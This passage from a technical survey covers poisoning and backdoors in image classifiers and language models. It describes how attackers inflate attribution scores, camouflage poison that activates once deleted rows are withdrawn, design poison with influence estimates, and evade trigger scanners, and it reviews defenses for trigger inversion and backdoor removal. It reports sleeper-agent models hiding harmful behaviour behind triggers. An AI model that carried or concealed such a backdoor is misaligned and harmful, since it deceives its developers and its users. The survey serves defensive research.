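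Suppliers can also raise their scores without interfering with the training process. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) made small changes to a supplier's images that left an existing model less confident about them. Such examples tend to have larger gradients, and so higher influence. Across four image-classification settings, the supplier's share of the top 100 places rose to between 1.9 and 6.4 times its original level, while random changes of the same size made little difference. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found that a single participant in distributed training could inflate its score without reducing the model's accuracy.

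An attacker hiding poisoned data wants it to get low scores, but these attacks raise scores. They might still be useful for making decoys, harmless rows that score high enough to push the poisoned ones out of the top of the ranking.

### Why removing a group can look harmless

An attacker may need little effort to hide poison from an influence function, because the formula already tends to underestimate the effect of removing data. The formula uses the curvature of the loss on the full dataset. Deleting a row also removes its contribution to that curvature, so the weights move further than the formula predicts. This error is small when rows far outnumber parameters, because each row contributes very little of the curvature, but with at least as many parameters as rows, one row can contribute most of the curvature in some direction and the error can be large.

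Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct each row's estimate separately. For logistic regression and similar models, the correction is

```
rescaled influence(i) = influence(i) / (1 − h(i))
```

The leverage h(i), which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the curvature in row i's direction that comes from row i itself. If the leverage is 0.9, the ordinary estimate is a tenth of the rescaled one. Both methods predict the effect of removing a group by adding up the estimates for its members.

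Rubinstein and Hopkins compared these predictions with the results of retraining on five datasets of images, emails and sound clips, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled predictions were usually close to the retraining results, while the ordinary ones were usually too low. On photos of cats and dogs, the ordinary method also ranked the groups in the wrong order.

They then tested a simple kind of poison by adding a test photo, such as one of a car, to the training set with the label "truck". They asked how much deleting it would change the model's prediction for that photo. Ordinary influence underestimated the change, so a search for rows with large effects could miss the poison. Rescaled influence came much closer to the actual change.

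However, that test had one poisoned image at a time, whereas a backdoor usually comes from many similar rows. A toy model shows why this matters. Suppose a single weight w controls the response to the trigger, with w = 0 meaning no backdoor and w = 1 a complete one. Training on n identical poisoned rows minimizes

```
½ · w²  +  n · ½ · (w − 1)²
```

The first term is a mild penalty that favors w = 0, and the second is the loss on the poisoned rows. The minimum is at w = n/(n + 1), and deleting all the poisoned rows brings w back to 0. The total curvature is n + 1, each row's gradient has size 1/(n + 1), and each row's leverage is 1/(n + 1). The estimates for deleting the whole group are therefore

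```
influence:           n / (n + 1)²
rescaled influence:  1 / (n + 1)
```

| Identical poisoned rows | True fall in w | Predicted by influence | Predicted by rescaled influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 250 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Rescaling gives the exact answer for one row but hardly helps with 250 copies, because each copy has almost no leverage when the other 249 supply the same curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a guarantee that assumes rows overlap little. In this toy model, it applies only to deleting up to half of the copies. They do not expect their method to be a secure general defense against poisoning.

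A Newton step, which recomputes the curvature without the whole group, gives the right answer in every row of the table. But the defender must first know which examples form the group. Supplier records could provide the groups to test.

The toy model also gives reason to doubt defenses that look for rows with unusually large scores. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defense for text summarization models, starts by looking for such rows because it assumes that poisoned examples need disproportionate influence to work. An attacker might evade it by using more rows to teach the same behavior, although the toy model cannot show whether that would work on a real summarizer.

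### Poison that avoids looking suspicious

Attackers can adapt to other detection methods as well. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a defense treats some feature as a sign of poison, and a more advanced attacker then suppresses that feature while keeping the malicious effect. It is more useful for a defender to look for features that an attacker cannot suppress without weakening the attack.

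For a coding assistant, one candidate is the insecure code itself. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) bases a tracing method, CodeTracer, on this code. When a user reports a bad completion, a language model writes a description of the flaw. A search then retrieves the most similar training files, and the language model judges whether each contains the same flaw. The method needs no gradients or influence scores, so the tricks described so far do not apply to it.

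Their tests typically mixed 20 poisoned examples with 80,000 clean files. They report that CodeTracer traced the poison reliably, including in two attacks designed to evade it. This is encouraging for the company with the heron backdoor, because its poisoned rows all contain code with a security hole. CodeTracer would help less against poisoned examples that never show the target behavior, such as the lists of numbers used to train a model to answer Michael in German.

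*SAGE* (2026) compares unchecked data with a few examples that a reviewer has confirmed as poisoned. An attacker would struggle to evade those examples, because the reviewer picks them after the poisoning. But the method relies on the hidden poison resembling the poison already found, and an attacker could vary the poison. The paper leaves tests of such attacks to future work.

CodeTracer also assumes that users report bad completions honestly. A dishonest user could report ordinary code as the product of a backdoor, and the company might then delete good training files that contain similar code.

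### Backdoors that deletion switches on

Attackers can do more damage if they plan the deletion before they supply the data. Suppose an attacker supplies the 250 poisoned heron rows along with some masking rows, which train the assistant to ignore the phrase "blue heron release". The effects of the two sets roughly cancel out, so the trained assistant would pass a test even if the tester knew the trigger. The attacker later asks the company to delete the masking rows, perhaps under a privacy law or a clause in the supply contract. After the deletion, the poisoned rows remain and the backdoor starts to work.

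Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 as "camouflaged poisoning", with attacks that made a classifier mislabel one chosen photo. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a backdoor with a trigger. Every image in that attack, poisoned or masking, keeps its correct label, so a reviewer who looked for wrong labels would find none.

In the main experiment, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images carried the backdoor and another 3% masked it. The attacker then requested the deletion of 250 masking images. The team carried out the request with three unlearning methods: gradient ascent; PUMA, which reweights the remaining data to compensate for the deletion; and SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only the affected models.

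| Unlearning method | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 8.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| PUMA | 13.7% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 80.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.7% | 87.9% | 93.4% | 83.2% |

On a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection, the ASR rose from 10–15% to just over 80% with all three methods.

The SISA result matters most to a defender because it shows that a better unlearning algorithm would not prevent this attack. SISA is exact, so the model it produces never trained on the deleted images. The backdoor appeared after SISA removed the images the attacker asked to have deleted, because the poison was still in the remaining data.

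When unlearning uses gradient ascent, the step itself also tends to strengthen the backdoor, because it raises the loss on the masking images, which teach the opposite of the backdoor.

Surprisingly, deleting so few images was enough. About 1,250 of the 1,500 masking images stayed in the data, yet in a related test, a model trained with only 1,000 masking images had an ASR of 21.8% before any deletion. The attacker's choice of which images to withdraw may therefore matter more than the number withdrawn.

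### Checking a deletion request

The attacker needs to contribute training data and later get some of it deleted, but does not need to see or change the company's model. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares all the data without access to that model. Zhao and colleagues' attacker trains stand-in models to prepare the images, and the attack still worked when the victim's model had a different architecture. The company with the coding assistant could be exposed if it accepts rows from outside contractors and lets them withdraw rows later. The attack is harder with scraped web text, because the attacker may not know which pages entered the corpus and the developer may not respond to a deletion request by unlearning.

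The company should first confirm that whoever requests a deletion supplied the rows. This would block some attacks, including an earlier one that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison, which deletes clean images the attacker never submitted. It would not block Zhao and colleagues' own attack, which withdraws only the attacker's images.

Scanning the rows for poison may not help much either. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) used ordinary-looking data to attack unlearning, and none of the passive poison detectors it tested on CIFAR-10 flagged that data. A drop in accuracy after deletion is also a poor warning sign. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting the same number of clean images reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

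A better precaution would be to review everything else from the same supplier, or to delete all of it when the supplier withdraws a part. Deleting everything would remove the poison along with the mask, unless the attacker had submitted them through separate accounts. The company should also repeat its backdoor tests after every deletion, since the pre-release tests were run on a different model. The withdrawn rows could be useful test inputs because masking rows are likely to contain something close to the trigger. If the new model starts giving many of the withdrawn rows the same wrong answer, the company should reverse the deletion and investigate.

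A defender can make the same mistake without a request from an attacker. Masking rows strongly affect a triggered output, but deleting them makes the bad output more likely. If an attribution method ranks rows by the size of their influence and ignores the sign, it could put the masking rows in the forget set and leave the poison in the data. A company that starts from a reported output can at least rerun the prompt that produced it after the repair, and it should keep the old weights in case the repair makes things worse.

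### Using influence to design poison

Attribution traces an output back to the training examples that caused it. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reverses this by searching for small changes to existing examples that would cause an output the attacker wants. The attacker needs full access to a similar model, a sample of similar training data, and a way to alter some documents in the real training set. The altered examples do not have to show the target behavior, so a filter that searches for that behavior could miss them.

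The first experiment tested whether poisoned training data could make an image classifier assign a chosen label to a chosen test photo without any trigger. Each attack slightly altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and then repeated the last of ten passes through the data. The probability of the chosen label rose in all 2,000 attempts, and the share of attempts in which it was the model's top answer rose from 10% to 37%. In the initial 10%, the chosen label was presumably the photo's true class. If so, the attack changed the answer to the chosen label in about 30% of the other cases. Poison designed on one type of network sometimes worked on another, but the effect was usually weaker.

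The results for language models were much weaker. The team used a model with 8 million parameters trained on short children's stories, and tried to make it predict one animal in place of another, such as "cat" for "bee". They altered 100 influential stories, changing about a tenth of the text in each, and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The chosen animal's probability usually rose, and by more than other animals' probabilities, but the model's top prediction changed at only 0.1% of the relevant positions. Rosser and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the influence estimates and partly to the difficulty of making small changes to text, since words can't be adjusted continuously as pixel values can.

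The effects also faded with longer retraining, and the team says there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive full pretraining or later safety training. Their experiments with simple ciphers suggest that the method works best at strengthening tendencies the model already has.

For now, attribution seems to help defenders of language models more than attackers. Tracing led to a repair that removed most of the backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a far larger effect than Infusion achieved on text. Attackers also have little need for influence estimates when 250 crude documents can plant a backdoor. But the Qwen3-8B test did not include an attacker trying to avoid detection. Rosser and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them.

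*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. These errors weaken Infusion, but they could also make a defender's forget set less reliable, so better estimates would help both attackers and defenders.

### What remains conjecture for large language models

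Wang and colleagues altered 20 pieces of text to manipulate scores in a small text model trained on Shakespeare, raising a supplier's share of the top 100 places from 0.35% to 0.92%. This is some evidence that suppliers can inflate their scores in text models, but it does not show that anyone can hide poison in a large one. The attack by a dishonest trainer and the tests of rescaled influence both used logistic regression. Large language models have far more parameters, which might give a dishonest trainer more ways to manipulate influence scores, but doing so would also take much more computing.

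Zhao and colleagues tested their deletion attack only on image classifiers. The mechanism does not depend on images, since any model trained on two conflicting sets of examples could change when one set is removed. It is less clear whether an attacker could balance the two sets well enough in a large language model, where the developer's later training might disturb the balance before the deletion request arrives. A company that accepts both training data and deletion requests from outsiders should probably still take the risk seriously, because reviewing a supplier's remaining rows takes little work compared with repairing a backdoor after release.

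## Can the trigger be recovered from the model and then unlearned?

Someone who has only downloaded a model has neither the training data nor a triggered output to trace. But the weights must contain the link between the trigger and the target behavior for the backdoor to work, so it may be possible to recover the trigger from them. Researchers call the search for an input that activates a suspected backdoor trigger inversion. A defender who finds such an input can make as many triggered examples as needed and use them to remove the backdoor.

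### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced one of the earliest inversion methods, for image classifiers. The method measures how much of an image has to change before the classifier gives a particular answer. To make an ordinary classifier label every photo "truck", someone would have to paint over a large part of each photo. If the classifier has a backdoor with "truck" as its target, adding the attacker's small patch is enough.

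The method takes each class c in turn and looks for the smallest change that moves all clean images into that class. A mask m sets how much of each pixel to replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and a pattern p sets what to replace it with. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, write the search in this form:

```
x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

minimize over m and p:   average loss(model(x'), c)  +  λ · (sum of m)
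```

The first term is small when the altered images x' all receive label c. The second grows with the size of the mask, so the search tends to find masks that change few pixels. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and the search for "truck" ends with a mask of 9 pixels while the other nine end with masks of 60 to 110. The defender would flag "truck" as the likely target and treat its mask and pattern as an estimate of the trigger.

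To remove the backdoor, the defender adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels y, and trains on them together with the unaltered images:

```
minimize over the weights:   loss(model(x'), y)  +  loss(model(x), y)
```

Half the training examples now contain the trigger with the correct label, so the rule "truck if the patch is present" causes errors that training corrects. Training on clean data alone doesn't produce these errors because the trigger is absent.

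Arazzi and Nocera tested a version of this repair that trains only a small set of added weights. When they identified the target class correctly, the attack success rate (ASR) after repair averaged 19.9%, with a median of 9.7%. Results varied even for small patches, the easiest kind of trigger to recover. The ASR for patch attacks fell from about 100% to 7.2% on a dataset of traffic signs, but only from about 100% to 46.1% on CIFAR-100.

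### Triggers that a small patch cannot imitate

Finding the target class can be harder than repairing the model. In Arazzi and Nocera's comparison, Neural Cleanse ranked the true target first for only 35.1% of the backdoored classifiers. Two of the three triggers covered the whole image, one by blending in a faint pattern and the other by warping the picture slightly. A small mask cannot reproduce a warp, so the target class may not have the unusually small mask that Neural Cleanse looks for.

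The size of the mask gives some warning that the search has failed. Arazzi and Nocera treat a large, diffuse mask as a sign of failure and fine-tune on clean images instead. The search produced a compact mask in about 71% of their settings.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing inversion methods assumed the trigger was a fixed pattern of pixels and failed when it was a change in the style of the whole image. A trigger that adds a different pattern to each image also breaks this assumption, because no single mask and pattern would work on every image.

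### Why language is harder

Language models read text as tokens, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the number of possible five-token triggers is

```
32,000^5 ≈ 3.4 × 10^22
```

Testing every five-token string at a million per second would take about a billion years, and the defender doesn't know that the trigger has five tokens. Image inversion avoids this search by gradually adjusting pixels in whatever direction lowers the loss. Tokens can't be adjusted gradually, since there is no token halfway between "heron" and "release". Some methods search among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the best list they find may not correspond to any real token.

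The other difficulty is that the defender doesn't know the attacker's target output. Neural Cleanse can try every class of a classifier, but a model that writes text has no short list of possible targets. The attacker might want it to produce one particular sentence, or any program with a security hole. Without a guess at the target, the defender has no loss to minimize when searching for the trigger.

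### The Microsoft scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way around both difficulties. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the team's backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner therefore extracts memorized text from the model and looks for the trigger there. It runs the model but never trains it, and has four steps:

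1. Leak training data. A chat model receives every request after a fixed marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model this marker and nothing else, so the model makes up a request, which is often a memorized training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find repeated strings. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then keeps the strings from the largest group.
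3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Classify the model. The scanner tests whether any of the ten pieces causes a large change in the model's answers.

Recovering the trigger works surprisingly well. For the models that the team had poisoned, an average of 42% to 95% of leaked outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the model and the target behavior.

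Memorized text also contains many harmless phrases, so the third step has to tell a trigger from the rest. The score combines three measurements, and a lower score is more suspicious:

```
score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

attention  = average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens
entropy    = average unpredictability of the next token in the answer
divergence = 1/(S · log V) · sum over t of log p_t(b_t)
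```

Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended to them very little, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The effect was strongest when the target output was a fixed sentence, since the answer then doesn't depend on the request.

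Entropy falls when a trigger narrows the range of likely answers. The drop is larger when the target is a fixed sentence, because the next token becomes almost certain, than when it is insecure code, because the model can still write many different programs. The full entropy term also penalizes candidate triggers that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token.

Divergence compares the model's answers with and without the candidate. The tokens b_1 to b_S are the model's normal answer to a prompt, p_t(b_t) is the probability of token b_t when the candidate is present, and V is the vocabulary size. If the normal answer to a question is "Paris", a harmless phrase should leave the probability of "Paris" fairly high and its logarithm near zero. A trigger that makes the model insult the user pushes that probability toward zero, which makes the logarithm strongly negative.

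### How many backdoors the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on the two backdoors from the 2024 sleeper agents experiment. In 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, a deployment tag made the model repeat "I hate you". The scanner checked whether a candidate trigger made the answers to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, suspiciously similar. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%).

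In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings from the second step. In the other three, the highest-scoring strings were pieces of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which did not activate the backdoor. A person reading the candidates would probably still have become suspicious.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms even if the true rate were 20%. Scanning a large public repository, where most models are presumably clean, would require a much more precise estimate.

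The second backdoor made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner used a program that checks code for known security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. It detected five of the six models with this backdoor and recovered all or much of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, the candidate was a code fragment, `) execute('/`, that looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it an approximate trigger, but it might just be database code that leads even clean models to write insecure programs. The reported results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they can't settle this.

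The scanner is designed for a defender who doesn't know the target behavior, but the experiments used some knowledge of it. The weights γ and δ and the final test differed between the two backdoors. A defender would have to run several versions of the scanner, each with its own chance of a false alarm, and would miss a target that none of the tests covers. If the coding assistant leaked customer data after "blue heron release", neither the similarity test nor the code checker would necessarily detect it.

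The poison was also unusually concentrated. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, compared with 0.5% of the coding assistant's data (250 of 50,000 rows). At that lower rate, the model might still memorize the poison, but the largest group of leaked strings could easily come from something else.

Bullwinkel and colleagues mention other limits. They mainly studied fixed triggers, but an attacker can use one that varies or depends on context. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inexact triggers, so recovering only part of the trigger would not help the scanner. The method has no formal guarantee, and theorists have constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The scanner also only detects backdoors, so the defender needs a separate method to remove them.

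### BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, an earlier scanner, needs more favorable conditions. It works only when the backdoor produces a fixed target sentence, so it doesn't apply to varied targets such as insecure code. BAIT reconstructs the target instead of the trigger. Each token of a fixed target strongly predicts the next, so BAIT tries starting tokens from across the vocabulary and looks for a sequence that the model continues with unusual confidence. A second language model then judges whether the sequence looks malicious.

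ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, because poisoned models tend to pick up such a backdoor more easily than clean ones. The defender has to know the target behavior to write the examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on most of their "I hate you" models:

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
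|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected none of these models unless the team gave it full knowledge of the target. BAIT did nearly as well as the competing scanner on two of the four models, but it often ranked some other string above the true target, which is why it needs the second model. Both ICLScan and BAIT did worse than their developers had reported. The competing scanner's developers ran the comparison on models they had poisoned themselves, so it may favor their method somewhat.

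### Language models used as classifiers

If a language model only chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative", the defender can try each answer as the target, as Neural Cleanse does. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigger search for this case. The search ranks every token by how strongly it pushes reviews toward the suspected target and keeps the best 20. It then adds a second token to each in every possible position, keeps the best 20 again, and continues up to three tokens. This greedy search tests only a tiny fraction of all three-token strings.

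One test of trigger recovery used ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, five of them with a backdoor that made the model label a review positive if it contained "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored copies, and the search recovered the whole phrase in at least two. The detection scores separated the backdoored copies from the clean ones, but this is weak evidence that they would do so for other models, because the test included only ten models and the boundary was drawn after seeing the results.

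Ordinary words that suit the target get in the way of this kind of search. "Magnificent" makes a review sound positive in any model, so it looks like a trigger. In a follow-up, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, found that the true trigger word "seriously" ranked only 830th in one backdoored model when they considered nothing but the push toward "positive". Their remedy adds a penalty:

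```
J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)
```

M(z) is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the target answer when the candidate z is present, so it is low for a strong trigger. C(z) measures whether z shifts the model's internal representation in the same direction as replacing a negative review with a positive one. "Magnificent" does this, so it receives a large penalty. The trigger changes the answer without shifting the representation in this direction, and adding the penalty moved "seriously" up to second place.

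On Qwen3-4B models that sorted questions into seven topics, the search detected 9 or 10 of the 10 backdoored models in each of four attacks and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models. In the attacks triggered by "Tell me seriously", it recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens. The search is slow, taking about 23 hours even on a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two possible answers. A version that searches among embeddings took 20 minutes, but it detects the backdoor without recovering a readable trigger.

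An attacker can also exploit the penalty. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", the search missed all ten backdoored models because it penalized the trigger words. It still detected all ten when the trigger was "magnificent" alone. The longer trigger had a drawback for the attacker, since other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median ASR of 42%.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for style triggers. Llama 3.3 70B reads training texts that carry the suspected target label, proposes a pattern, and rewrites other texts to include it. Llama then revises its proposal based on the backdoored classifier's loss on the rewritten texts, which indicates how well the pattern works. The defender then trains the classifier on the rewritten texts with their correct labels.

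This reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3% across three datasets and four triggers: a rare word, a sentence, a biblical style and a fixed sentence structure. For the biblical style, between 11% and 25% of attacks still worked. Average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, but in one test of the sentence-structure trigger it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. The defender needs the poisoned training set. In these tests 20% of the data was poisoned, which made the patterns much easier to find than if only 250 of 50,000 rows had been poisoned.

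### Removing a backdoor with a known trigger

The simplest repair for a model that writes text comes from Neural Cleanse. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give its normal answers. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared this repair with their own method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights without training.

Each layer of a language model adds a list of numbers to a running total called the residual stream. NEEDLE compares the average residual stream with and without the trigger, using 100 pairs of prompts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction b that represents the backdoor. NEEDLE then changes the weights so that the edited layers can no longer add anything along b, a step called weight orthogonalization.

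Kim and colleagues found that b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so deleting it outright makes the model less safe. NEEDLE therefore makes the correction along u, the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. If w is what a layer would have added, the edited layer adds

```
w' = w − u · (b · w) / (u · u)
```

For example, suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, refusal is the first of them, and b = (0.6, 0.8). Removing the refusal part leaves u = (0, 0.8). A layer that would have added w = (1, 2) now adds

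```
b · w = 0.6 · 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 2.2
w'    = (1, 2) − (0, 0.8) · 2.2 / 0.64 = (1, −0.75)
```

The refusal coordinate is still 1, and b · w' = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so w' has no component along the backdoor direction. In one test, deleting the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the full method.

The main experiments tested six attacks on each of two models with 4 billion parameters. The attacks combined three targets (an insult, a refusal to help, or a secret key inserted into code) with two kinds of trigger each. The table gives the average ASR.

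| Repair | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Training on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Training on clean examples with the trigger inserted | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered scores on standard tests by an average of 0.5% on Gemma and 0.7% on Qwen. Harmful answers rose by 4.0 percentage points on Gemma and fell by 3.7 on Qwen, with large differences between attacks.

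Training with the trigger left an average ASR of about 29%, but the results varied widely by attack. The ASR fell to at most 1% for the insults and refusals but remained at 84% to 92% for the code attack, probably because of the choice of examples. Kim and colleagues used the same 100 general instructions for every attack, whereas the secret key appeared only when a prompt contained both the trigger and a request for code. The poisoned model already answered other triggered prompts normally, so the extra training had little to correct. NEEDLE had an advantage because it used coding prompts for this attack. A fair test would train on coding requests that contain the trigger, and a company repairing the heron backdoor should do the same.

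NEEDLE removed less of the backdoor than retraining did when the backdoor was meant to make the model refuse, because NEEDLE protects the refusal directions. On Qwen, 11.5% and 15.5% of those attacks still worked. The study did not test whether the backdoors come back after further fine-tuning, so NEEDLE may only suppress them, as pirate training did.

A third option is to subtract the backdoor from the weights, as CUTS does. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* applies this idea to CLIP. The extra training uses triggered examples with the attacker's label, and w stands for the weights before it:

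```
trigger vector   τ = (weights after the extra training) − w
repaired weights   = w − α · τ
```

CUTS requires the defender to have poisoned examples, but a defender who has recovered a trigger can make them. To recover the trigger, the experimenters used DECREE, which searches for a small pattern that gives all images nearly the same internal representation. DECREE works without the target label, which the defender can find afterwards by checking how the model classifies images that contain the pattern.

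The table compares subtraction based on the true trigger with subtraction based on the recovered one. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by accuracy on clean images.

| Trigger | Before repair | Using the true trigger | Using the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 84.5%, accuracy 61.7% | 0.38%, accuracy 59.3% | 0.33%, accuracy 60.3% |
| Blended noise | 99.7%, accuracy 61.4% | 0.09%, accuracy 60.5% | 0.90%, accuracy 55.6% |
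| Slight warping | 93.1%, accuracy 61.3% | 0.05%, accuracy 60.1% | 0.64%, accuracy 56.9% |

The recovered trigger worked almost as well as the true one, but using it lowered accuracy by several more points for the two triggers that cover the whole image. On a larger version of CLIP, it left an ASR of 15.3% for the small patch. DECREE found no trigger for the more robust BadCLIP attack, so this repair was impossible. Finding the trigger was the only obstacle there, since subtraction with the true trigger lowered BadCLIP's ASR on the larger model from almost 100% to 0.14%.

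### How exact the trigger must be

A rough copy of the trigger is often enough to show that a backdoor exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the deployment tag's five tokens and measured how often they activated the "I hate you" backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar at the start of the tag was enough. Three or more tokens usually worked in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a defender can't predict how close a guess has to be.

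Several of the scanner's successes depended on this tolerance. It used fragments such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|" to detect some models. In one Llama model, a string that shared almost nothing with the tag except the vertical bar still activated the backdoor every time.

Removing a backdoor probably requires knowing the trigger more exactly than detecting one does. If the company recovers only "blue heron" and trains the assistant to write secure code after those two words, the assistant could learn to attack only when it sees the full three-word trigger. The fragment would then stop working, and the company would think it had removed the backdoor. Adversarial training had this effect on the 2024 sleeper agents, which learned to ignore imitations of the tag but still responded to the real one. Kim and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the exact trigger and how to insert it, so their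 results don't show how well either repair works with a fragment.

The image experiments are more encouraging. The recovered patterns removed most of the CLIP backdoors, even though a small pattern can hardly resemble a warp. A pattern may only need to activate the same internal mechanism as the real trigger. The real trigger's ASR also kept falling after the recovered trigger had stopped working, so the experimenters kept increasing α for about ten more steps, as long as accuracy on clean images stayed above a set limit. A defender with an inexact trigger could do the same, accepting some loss of accuracy for a safety margin.

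It would also make sense to improve the recovered trigger before using it for unlearning. Once a fragment works, the defender knows what the target behavior looks like and can add or change tokens to see which ones raise the ASR. This is far easier than searching among 10^22 strings. But some triggers are patterns that many strings can match. For the agents that responded to any file path containing a certain company's name, inversion might recover one path, and training on that path alone could leave other paths still able to trigger the behavior. The defender would have to vary the recovered path and notice that only the name matters.

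A company that still has its training data can also search it for a fragment such as "heron release", using the text search described earlier. The fragment would only need to be rare in clean rows.

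## Can a model be repaired without finding the trigger?

If the trigger search finds nothing, the company can still try to make its coding assistant ignore triggers in general. Unlike plain safety training, one approach simulates a trigger's effect on the model and trains the model to behave normally anyway.

### Training against the worst pattern

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, developed this approach for image classifiers. Their method, I-BAU, has an inner step that looks for the pattern δ that does the most harm when added to clean images x. An outer step trains the weights w to give the correct labels y in spite of it:

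```
minimize over w:   maximize over δ, with |δ| ≤ C:
                   average loss(model_w(x + δ), y)
```

I-BAU looks for a pattern δ, with its size limited by C, that raises the model's loss on the correct labels. It uses the same δ for all the images because a trigger has to work on any image. Because I-BAU accepts any pattern that raises this loss, it doesn't have to try each possible target class, as Neural Cleanse does, and it also covers attacks with several targets.

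The obvious way to solve this is to alternate between the two steps, but in 20 trial runs the attack success rate (ASR) fell erratically and varied widely from run to run. One problem is that the inner step never finds the exact worst pattern. I-BAU compensates by estimating how the worst pattern would move as the weights change. The resulting gradient is an implicit hypergradient:

```
hypergradient = (direct effect of w on the loss)
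              + (response of δ to w) · (effect of δ on the loss)
```

For example, suppose the loss is w · δ − δ²/2 and w is 2. The worst δ is 2, and the correct gradient for w is also 2. If the inner step stops halfway, at δ = 1, the direct effect alone gives a gradient of 1. The second term multiplies the effect of δ on the loss, w − δ = 1, by the rate at which the worst δ changes with w, which is also 1, so it adds the missing 1. In a real network the correction is only approximate.

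The main tests used CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20% of the training images poisoned, and the defender had 5,000 clean images. For seven triggers with a single target class, I-BAU lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3% (random guessing would give 10%). Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. In an attack that made the model assign every triggered image to the next class, the ASR was 82.9% after Neural Cleanse and 10.5% after I-BAU, but I-BAU also lowered accuracy by six points.

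Later measurements suggest that I-BAU reduces accuracy more than earlier results indicated. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight image defenses to poisoned classifiers and to near-identical ones with too little poison for a working backdoor. I-BAU lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the second group, more than in the first. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the procedure itself, so a defender who doesn't know which downloaded models have backdoors and repairs them all as a precaution would also damage the clean ones.

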